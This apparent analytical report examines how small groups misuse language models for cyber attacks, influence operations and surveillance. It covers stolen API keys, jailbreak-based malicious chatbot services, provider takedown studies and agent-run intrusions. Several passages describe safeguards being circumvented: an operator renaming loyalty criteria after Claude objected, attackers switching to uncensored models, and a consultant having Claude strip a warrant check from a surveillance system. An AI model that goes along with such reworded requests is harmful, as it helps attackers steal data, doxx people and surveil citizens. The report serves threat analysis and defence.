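Companies leave API keys in published code and mobile apps by mistake, and malware copies them from infected computers. Kirk describes one collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for big technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys. Mitchell reports that some malware now also looks for the configuration files of AI coding assistants, because these may contain keys in readable form.

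Anthropic lists "loot", "compute" and "cover" as the benefits of stealing a key. The thief can sell the key or run models at the victim's expense, and the provider's records show the thief's activity as the victim's. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist's campaign against European political parties ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

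The security industry calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, draws on investigations at several cloud and AI providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

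Very little of that money reaches the thieves. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the same investigation, describes hackers who sold unlimited AI use for $60 while a victim received a bill for nearly $1 million. A seller who pays nothing for the model makes a profit at almost any price. A victim's bill is therefore a poor measure of what buyers would have paid or how much harm they did with the model.

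A small group can buy model access from resellers who use stolen keys. Brokers buy the keys and supply them to the resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out, then switch to the next. One criminal group that Google tracks collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other gangs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The buyer needs some money and a contact, which are easier to find than a skilled hacker.

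A stolen key can stop working at any moment, because the owner may notice the bill or the provider may notice the behaviour. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans an account, according to *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, 龙's Chinese report on a *Financial Times* interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team. A group also loses less if it stores its instructions, files and memory on its own computers, because it can load them into the next account. If it keeps everything in the provider's chat window, it loses its work along with its access.

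### Services that sell a model and a prompt together

Some criminals sell ready-made chat services to buyers who don't want to write prompts. These services supposedly produce malware or phishing emails without refusing. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of these services in *Malla* and called them "Mallas", short for malicious applications of language models.

The researchers drew up 145 search terms and collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4, then checked the text and images by hand. Only 25 listings were relevant, and these advertised 14 services. The researchers also searched for free, publicly posted projects, which brought the total to 212 examples. Commercial services were still rare in the first year after ChatGPT's release, although early reporting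 on criminal chatbots could suggest they were common.

Lin and colleagues bought working copies of seven of the 14 services and got two more as free samples. They identified the underlying models by reading the services' code, monitoring their network traffic and analysing their output, and found eight across all the examples. Two services, BadGPT and XXXGPT, were built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Others used open-weight models that would answer almost anything. Most sellers relied on prompts rather than fine-tuning a model, and the researchers recovered 182 different jailbreak prompts.

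Prices for these services ranged from $5 to $199, compared with $399 for malicious code from a traditional vendor. WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months. But when the researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, they never received access, and forum users complained of similar treatment. WormGPT's revenue therefore shows that criminals wanted such a tool, but not that it worked well. Of the services that did work, some wrote usable malicious code or readable phishing emails, but most were poor at building fake websites.

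The models in that study are long out of date, and the market has changed since. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the market had "matured" in 2025, with several products that combined help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. But advertisements are weak evidence of what such products can do. Sophos' *AI in the underground* collected examples from criminal forums in 2026 but did not validate the sellers' claims.

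Google did investigate one of these products, Xanthorox, closely. Its sellers advertised it as a custom-built, self-hosted AI that protected its users' privacy and could generate malware and phishing material. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), it ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Google's Gemini, rather than on a custom model. Xanthorox's makers had connected these products using open-source software. Google disabled the accounts and projects it linked to the service.

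Customers who chose Xanthorox to keep their requests away from the big AI companies were sending some of those requests to Google. They also depended on accounts that Google could close, a risk that a self-hosted model would have avoided. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature commercial ones instead. Its evidence on Xanthorox is strong because Google is well placed to know when someone is using Gemini. Google would be much less likely to notice a service that ran entirely on an open-weight model, and Lin and colleagues found some such services in 2023.

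Buying a packaged service makes sense for a small group mainly if none of its members can write a prompt. A member with some patience could often build the same thing from an ordinary account and a saved instruction file, and would know which model it ran on.

### What a small budget buys

The AI research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop.

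The price in that example fell much faster than average, and estimates differ widely depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that put the annual fall at about 3-fold for one set of competition mathematics problems and 25-fold for another. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. If prices fell roughly 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1,000 a month today would cost about $77 a month after one year and $6 a month after two, as long as the group was satisfied with today's quality.

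Many jobs are already cheap, so a group writing short messages has little financial reason to steal access. If a group sends 500 messages a day, each with the 2,000-token instruction from the earlier comparison with fine-tuning, processing the instruction costs 20 cents a day with GPT-5.6 Luna and $8 with Claude Fable 5.2, even without caching. The answers cost extra.

The best models and long-running agents are still expensive. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month per user, and an agent that works for days can use far more tokens than a person typing questions. This helps explain why theft is growing even as the price of any fixed level of ability falls. Underground sellers offer access to leading models at discounts of up to 97%, according to 龙, which would bring a $200 subscription down to $6.

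Stolen access has nevertheless become more expensive. Mitchell reports Google's finding, from September 2026, that average underground prices for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had more than doubled during the year. Sales also seem to have grown. Kasada, a security company, counted an average of six paid AI accounts sold each day on the criminal marketplaces it monitors. Three months later, in the first quarter of 2026, the average was 3,845 a day. Kasada described supply as essentially flat. A 640-fold jump from such a low base probably reflects changes in those marketplaces more than in the whole trade, but the rise in both prices and sales suggests that demand is growing faster than supply.

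A 13-fold fall in price is a discount of about 92%, close to what the black market offers. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a given test score, while the sellers discount subscriptions. Still, it suggests that a group content with last year's abilities can save about as much by waiting as by buying stolen access, with far less risk of fraud. Stolen access is worth more to a group that needs the newest model now or wants its activity to appear under someone else's name.

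Hultquist argued that cheap stolen computing gives attackers an economic advantage, because defenders have to pay full price. His argument applies most to groups running many agents around the clock. For a group with a few hundred dollars a month and a modest task, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Such a group will usually have more trouble finding someone who can write good instructions and keeping an account open long enough to use them.

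## What have small groups done with prompted models in cyber attacks?

Researchers learn how attackers use language models mainly by studying accounts that a provider has closed, reading logs that attackers left on their own computers, and following what criminals tell each other on forums. These methods cover different people, which explains much of the disagreement over how far a model can make up for a lack of hacking skill.

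### The accounts Anthropic closed

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic closed more accounts in that period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify what the user had done.

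The researchers summarised the activity on each account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics (goals, such as stealing data) and techniques (ways of achieving them). The summaries contained 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

Most users wanted help with preparation. On 574 accounts (69%), they asked for help developing capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware. On about 65%, they asked for help disguising files or code so that security software would miss them. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) involved using Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

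Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the attacker, including how clear the malicious intent was, how technically sophisticated the activity looked and how hard the attacker tried to avoid detection. Another 35 depended on how much the model could contribute to the harm and how easily the user's interface allowed automation. The last 30 depended on the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

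The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Activity also shifted towards the later stages of an attack. Looking up the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers with low or moderate skill had begun to use models in live operations as well as preparation.

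They acknowledge that part of the rise may come from investigators getting better at spotting dangerous users, which would increase the share of high scores even if attackers behaved as before. Using Claude for lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. Accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But the score gives extra weight to activities inside a victim's network, so the scoring method itself produces part of that relationship.

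The study also can't show how many attackers use AI, because it reports shares of a selected sample. Because of account rotation and resellers, the 832 accounts may not belong to 832 different attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid its monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Beginners who gave up after a few questions are probably missing too, because they left too little to classify.

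The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The suspected state group whose agent-run campaign Anthropic had described in November 2025 received the highest possible risk score, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its advantage was scaffolding that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to examine next, while people set the strategy and directed the final removal of data. The choice of interface was also a poor guide to risk. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but users who kept to the ordinary chat window had similar risk scores.

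### What attackers' own logs contain

Coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini save the user's prompts on the user's computer. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found in such logs from attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026). Because the logs come from several companies' tools, they give a broader view than one provider's records.

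The people in the logs used models in three main ways. Some had them write malicious software, some used them to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and many used them to search for flaws in other people's software. The last group included people hunting for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, so not everyone was necessarily planning a crime.

Safeguards did little to stop the attackers, most of whom got the help they wanted. The Talos researchers found no sophisticated techniques for deceiving the models. One model objected to a user who was preparing to knock websites offline, but only after the tools were finished. Another attacker met resistance and switched to an uncensored model. Biasini had hoped for more protection, but told Axios that providers are in a difficult position because their models also have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities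 for a living.

Attackers' results depended heavily on their existing skill. Novices could assemble malicious programs that worked, but the programs did little and the novices struggled to improve them. Advanced users built complex tools that astonished the Talos researchers.

One case shows that an attacker with limited skill can still do a good deal of damage. The attacker, whom Cisco took to be a novice-to-intermediate software developer, used AI to turn public information about a serious software flaw into an automated system for stealing logins. The system scanned 9,180 computers connected to the internet and took login details and source code from 54 of them, about one in 170. A professional might have succeeded more often, but automation made even this low success rate worthwhile.

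These logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so the sample probably contains too few cautious professionals. That makes the advanced work in it more striking, but it also means the logs can't show how common such work is.

### How far skill still matters

Anthropic's data seem to contradict the Talos finding. Guru and colleagues compared each account's technical sophistication with the rest of its risk score and found a correlation of r = 0.28. Differences in sophistication therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

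However, the two studies measured different outcomes. Talos researchers looked at what attackers built and did. Besides sophistication, Anthropic's score covers intent, evasion, the model's possible contribution, the interface and the actual or potential harm. Suppose a skilled programmer spends a week with Claude on well-made malware and never uses it, while a beginner tells an agent to copy files from a company's network. The beginner may well get more points for everything except sophistication, even though the programmer produced the better work.

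The studies also judged skill differently. In Anthropic's study, Claude graded sophistication from the user's prompts and tools. The grade covered the user's skill, the depth of the capabilities and whether the tools were custom-made, so a beginner's grade could rise if Claude wrote them a custom tool. The Talos researchers, reading logs full of impressive work, risked assuming that the user must have been skilled from the start, which would make skill seem to matter more than it did.

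The way accounts entered Anthropic's sample may have further weakened the correlation, making skill and risk look less closely related than they are among everyone who tries. The sample included only accounts that were closed because of what their users did and that had enough detail to classify, so unskilled users who got nowhere were less likely to appear than unskilled users who did something alarming.

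Guru and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the sophistication component. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. This recalculation doesn't test whether a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed.

The weak correlation mainly helps investigators decide which accounts to examine first, because a crude-looking account may be doing serious harm. It is much less useful as evidence about uplift, although Guru and colleagues sometimes describe their results that way, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without Claude. The Talos logs have the same gap. A better test would give skilled and unskilled people similar practice targets, with and without a model, and count how many targets each group broke into.

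Some of the skill may also come from instructions that others wrote. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked attackers experimenting with a publicly available instruction folder that condenses more than 85,000 software flaws that researchers reported to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. The folder should lead the model, through in-context learning, to examine new code more like an experienced analyst.

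Google gave no figures for how much the folder helped. A benefit is plausible, given how much expert instructions helped agents with the cybersecurity tasks in *SkillsBench*. A small group could download the same folder for free but would still need someone who could tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

### One hacktivist and 42 targets

The hacktivist Anthropic labels GTG-50029, mentioned earlier for using stolen keys, is the best example of one person doing a team's work. In the spring of 2026, this French speaker attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Euronews' Polish-language report *AI Anthropic używana do ataków na francuskie prawicowe organizacje* (2026) identified the targets as French far-right organisations.

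According to Anthropic, the hacktivist's agents explored targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations.

The attacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors, a mailbox with 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. One platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. The attacker also tampered with a news outlet's website to profile thousands of readers' browsers and look for the editors' logins.

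The hacktivist then built a search engine for doxxing, which means publishing people's private details to expose or intimidate them. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic did not explain the hacktivist's motives. The search engine suggests that exposing those people was a large part of the aim.

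It is harder to say how much of this the hacktivist could have done alone. Anthropic argues that a campaign on this scale would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. The search engine supports that view, because building it involved data cleaning, ranking and testing, which are slow jobs for one programmer. But the hacktivist was probably not a beginner. They got into at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. Claude helped to develop and debug that attack, so we can't tell from it how much of the expertise was the hacktivist's own.

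### Two undergraduates and their colleagues

GTG-10007, the hacking group that saved its campaign memory between sessions, has become known for its two student members, but it was larger than that suggests. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes "two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated exploit foundry", meaning a system that searches for software flaws and writes code to exploit them.

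Anthropic describes a sustained espionage operation by a team of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates in computing and communications. One of the two had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

The group targeted about 50 organisations, including companies and government agencies in several regions. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Other members or agents looked for flaws in security products, wrote malware and gathered intelligence. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including American military documents, and some of the research continued while the operators were away.

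In one month, the group's automated workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment, though any of these may turn out to be harmless or already known. In separate research on a major security product, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory.

Whether GTG-10007 counts as resource-scarce depends on the resource. Like nearly every hacking group, it almost certainly couldn't have trained a model like Claude. But it had a trained staff large enough to run several projects at once, shared infrastructure, and test copies of commercial products. Its intelligence gathering also matched a state's priorities, although that does not prove that a state paid for it.

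The case is therefore better evidence of what a model adds to a capable team than of what two students can do by themselves. The hacktivist is much more like a group with little money and few people, but may have been skilled.

### The view from criminal forums

Both cases come from an Anthropic report on notable and novel operations. Martin points out that it gives no overall figures on the scale of misuse. Sceptics also have reason to be cautious because security companies can attract customers and attention by presenting a few experiments as a major trend.

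Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) make the most detailed sceptical case in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They looked for ordinary criminals in a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 relevant threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They read 3,203 threads for their main analysis, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the search to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

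Hughes and colleagues found that criminals on forums talked a lot about AI, but saw little sign that it had changed hacking. People who could already program used chatbots for routine code and error messages, much as they had used web searches. Beginners often didn't know what to ask for or how to fix code that failed. When one user posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware, another suggested that it would pose little challenge to a threat analyst. The researchers found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a model to discover a new vulnerability.

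Beginners gained little from chatbots partly because they already had an easier option. Criminals have sold ready-made scripts and rented out attack services for years, so a newcomer can do harm without understanding the technology, and a chatbot can't easily improve on a script that already works. Many newcomers also join forums for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

Prompt sharing was less developed than one might expect from the large influence operations. Hughes and colleagues had thought that users might form a community to refine malware prompts, as artists do for image generators, but most of what users shared concerned jailbreaks. This may be changing. In 2026, forum users increasingly requested and advertised AI "skills", probably reusable instruction folders like those in *SkillsBench*.

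A second academic study, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, reports similar findings from more than 160 forum conversations over seven months. Criminals were curious about both legal and purpose-built AI tools, but they doubted how well the tools worked and worried about the effects on their businesses and security.

Safeguards also look more effective on the forums than in the Talos logs. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for leading models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. The logs come from people who kept using the tools, whereas the forums include complaints from people who got stuck. Attackers also need a lot of help that no filter would block. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that malicious users most often ask for help with research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

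### Where the sceptical case is weaker

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they could not observe invitation-only groups or people who work alone. The hacktivist had no obvious reason to explain a successful method to strangers. The researchers reply that a method that works usually creates a market for guides, tools and support, and that they found very little of this for AI-assisted hacking. Their reply is strong for crime that depends on buying and selling, but weaker for spies and hacktivists, who may have nothing to sell.

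Most of the threads they read closely were also from before 2026, and AI coding has spread quickly since, with forum users adopting Claude for programming in large numbers from January. The newer threads still contain many complaints from beginners who couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Other users finished software with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. The later sample is much smaller, but it doesn't suggest that better models had turned novices into capable hackers by July.

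Evidence from outside the forums shows that some criminals have gone further. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Several criminals had planned to use it against many victims, and Google may have stopped them in time.

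Google's analysts inferred the model's role from the code, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so they had no account records to confirm the inference. The case counts against the idea that criminals can't use AI to find new flaws. But the analysts described these criminals as prominent, so it also fits the idea that AI mostly strengthens people who are already capable.

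David Agranovich, a former US security official who now works at Google, compares AI to the commercial spyware industry, which sold customers capabilities they could not have built. He argues that attackers are now getting state-grade tools in a similar way. The hacktivist's campaign gives some support to that view, but the forum evidence suggests that such attackers were still unusual in mid-2026, at least among criminals who discuss their work in public.

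### Familiar attacks with cheaper labour

The attacks in Anthropic's September report mostly began with stolen logins, unpatched devices, exposed services or phishing. Some operators found new flaws, but no operation relied on a kind of attack new to defenders. Anthropic concluded that the main change was the cost of labour. AI agents explored networks, wrote tools and sorted stolen data, often for several victims at once.

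One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Skilled people could have used the same methods, but they would have had to study each unfamiliar system, and a small crew has few people who can do that.

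Cheaper labour changes which victims are worth attacking. An attack makes money on average when its chance of success multiplied by the payoff is greater than its cost. Suppose an attack on the housing charity has a 5% chance of bringing in $10,000, for an expected income of $500. A criminal who pays a hacker $800 for two days' work loses $300 on average. If an agent has the same chance of success and costs $100, including someone's time to supervise it, the criminal makes $400 on average and the charity becomes a profitable target.

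Breaking into and moving through the victim's network is only part of the work, though. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to profit from it. An agent that writes code faster also does little for a gang that can't move its money. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill was never the main limit on most criminal businesses, which also have to manage customers, turn stolen goods into cash and stay ahead of the police.

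Cheap technical labour should therefore help most where hacking itself was the obstacle. An extortion crew that already has a way to sell data can use the extra capacity immediately. A hacktivist doesn't need buyers and only has to get in and publish. That may be why one person's political campaign produced such dramatic results while many forum criminals, using similar models, were still struggling to make a living.

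## What have small groups done with them in propaganda, surveillance and fraud?

An influence operation tries to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. It needs a lot of text, which language models produce cheaply, but it also needs readers who trust the source. Surveillance and fraud are limited by other things, so the same prompting skills have helped some small groups much more than others.

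### The work a prompt takes over

Researchers had tried most of the writing tasks within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Creatively malicious prompt engineering* (Patel and Sattler, 2023) described experiments with GPT-3 prompts at the security company WithSecure. The model could draft email threads for phishing, copy a person's writing style, argue for a given opinion and write convincing fake news, even on subjects missing from its training data. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, this was evidence that such misuse was plausible.

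By 2026, groups were using models for propaganda, surveillance and fraud in real campaigns. Anthropic found a contractor with links to Russia who turned Telegram posts into Spanish articles for Latin American readers. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site that rewrote real reporting under invented bylines.

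Operators also use models for office work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts, job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal process for the staff of a radio station. The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude objected that the scoring rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

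A small group can prompt a model to invent a journalist in seconds, but the prompt can't get that journalist's articles in front of readers or give readers a reason to trust them.

### Seventy news sites and one radio station

According to Anthropic, LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, set up about 70 fake news sites in mid-2025, paired each with an X account, and backed them with more than 250 commenting accounts. The network started with almost no audience and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site.

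LKM's prompts set the format and length of each article and the number of links to other pages, partly to raise the sites in search rankings. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and based others on real journalism. LKM turned the same story into opposite political versions for different audiences, and added a political angle to stories that had none. Anthropic concluded from the mix of positions that the agency was selling influence to clients, although it couldn't confirm who they were. The biggest clue to their identity was a set of 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mostly supported its government.

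Most of the articles drew little observable engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience, so readers might have come later. But Anthropic's report covers only activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had already been running for several months when the operation was stopped.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution that investigators use to compare how far influence operations spread:

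- **One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Two:** it appears on several platforms without reaching new communities, or reaches new communities on a single platform.
- **Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Four:** it breaks out into mainstream media.
- **Five:** celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Six:** it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

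The scale measures spread, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

The Central African operation had a real broadcaster, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created and funded in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operator gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

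Anthropic gives no total for the operation's output, but one station in one country has a much narrower scope than 70 sites in 20 languages. The operation still reached Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Anthropic linked the operator to a Russian influence organisation controlled by the country's foreign intelligence service. A small group without such a sponsor would struggle to get a radio station, however well it wrote its prompts.

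An operation's reach is the number of items it publishes multiplied by the average number of people who see each one. Prompting a model increases the number of items at very little cost. It affects the average audience only if the text is good enough for strangers to find and share, and LKM's evidently wasn't. An earlier Russian campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article, and at those rates LKM's articles would have cost between about $670,000 and $1.8 million. A model reduces that to a small fraction, so many more groups can afford to publish at this scale. They then compete for the same readers, and the main limit on their reach becomes finding an audience.

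### Borrowed audiences

An example in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how much a tweet's reach depends on the audience of the account that posts it. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

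The follower counts differ by a factor of about 725 and the views by a factor of about 2,600, so followers probably explain much of the gap but not all of it. A single batch is a small sample, but the same model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, so the comparison is fairer than one between separate campaigns.

A group with few followers can reach a larger audience by placing articles in real news outlets. In another of OpenAI's cases, a for-hire operator in Pakistan and Russian-speaking users elsewhere defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts drew fewer than ten reactions. But regional news sites in Argentina ran some of their articles, which put the operation at the low end of Category Four. An operator probably in Russia got the same rating by placing articles on African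 news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist.

In these cases, easily produced writing may have helped with distribution, because an editor short of material may accept a free article that reads well. But OpenAI based both ratings on where the articles appeared, and a story on a regional website may have far fewer readers than a daily radio programme in the same category.

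OpenAI's later reports also suggest that reach depends mostly on factors other than AI text. One report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two Chinese networks that posted about American data centres, technology and tariffs. A private company working for provincial governments probably ran one of the networks. The activity got little or no observable engagement and stayed at Category One.

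OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts for the institute but none of the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from other publications. Anyone willing to plagiarise already has free content, so a model adds less than it seems to. The operation reached the lower end of Category Three. Its typical posts got few views, but most of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

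OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers Dark Clark, a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI still rated the campaign Category Five, higher than any operation it had disrupted before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

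People did the work that gave Dark Clark its credibility. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees produced much of the centre's research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Lautman (2026) adds in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators impersonated officials, planted false stories in legitimate media and tricked schools into holding events that served anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Some accounts of these successes come from the operators, who had reason to impress their superior.

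| Operation | Main use of the model | Main route to an audience | Breakout rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese data centre and tariff campaigns | Short comments and images | New or little-followed X accounts | One | OpenAI |
| LKM Company | Thousands of news articles | Its own fake sites and X accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Telegram channels and other social media | Low Three | OpenAI |
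| Rybar | Posts and translations | Accounts with large followings | High Three | OpenAI |
| Defence of Konstantin Rudnev | Articles and comments | Regional news sites | Low Four | OpenAI |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Scripts, posts and staff management | FM radio and local media | Four | Anthropic |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports | Local staff, institutions and media | Five | Bot Mutiny |

The operations with the highest ratings used channels that people already followed or trusted. But the ratings don't isolate the effect of those channels, because several of the operations also had state backing, more staff and more time.

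### When a campaign already has readers

Generated text should help a campaign most when it already has a way to reach readers. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-linked news site before and after it adopted a language model. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Other changes at the site could explain part of the increase in output, and the experiment showed the articles to people who might never have found them otherwise.

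The site in that study, DCWeekly, was an outlet for Storm-1516, a larger Russian operation that has used AI to reach its audience. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals, Drawing 55 Million Views* describes how the operation spread false stories about France on social media. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 55.8 million views for five of these stories between December 2024 and March 2025.

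At that point, NewsGuard had not yet seen the operation use a network of fake local news sites against France, although such networks were already a key part of its campaigns elsewhere. Euronews (2025) reports that the security company Recorded Future linked at least 200 new fake media sites to Storm-1516 between January and September 2025, including 141 that posed as French outlets. The operation therefore had a social media audience in France before NewsGuard saw it use sites much like LKM's there. The 55.8 million views may include bots and people scrolling past, so they don't measure how many people believed the stories.

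A persuasive model still needs an audience, and few campaigns can pay people to talk to it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement instead used an activist's existing contacts. It cloned his Telegram account and had Claude study about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Anthropic does not report whether any of them changed their views.

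### Surveillance needs staff more than an audience

A surveillance operation doesn't have to attract anyone. Its customer is often a government that already has the data, or the power to collect it, but lacks the staff to write software and read thousands of posts.

The consultant in Mali had such a customer. Anthropic describes Claude as the main engineering workforce for Lakana 360, a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from that function. Banning the consultant's account stopped further work with Claude but did not affect the finished system, because it runs on the customer's own computers with local models.

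This is good evidence that a model can do the work of a team of programmers, because one subscriber produced a system for a whole country. It is unknown how long the consultant would have needed without Claude. The state also supplied access to the phone networks, which no prompt could have provided.

Commercial vendors use models to classify people as well as to write code. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. The user also created more than 255 fake personas, some supporting the Iranian government and some opposing it.

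The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the personas against real targets. Journalists working from a leaked brochure had described a similar S2T product in February 2023. Claude may therefore have made an existing service cheaper to build and run, which is a smaller uplift than making a new one possible.

Some state offices have saved labour in the same way. A Chinese unit that monitored religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

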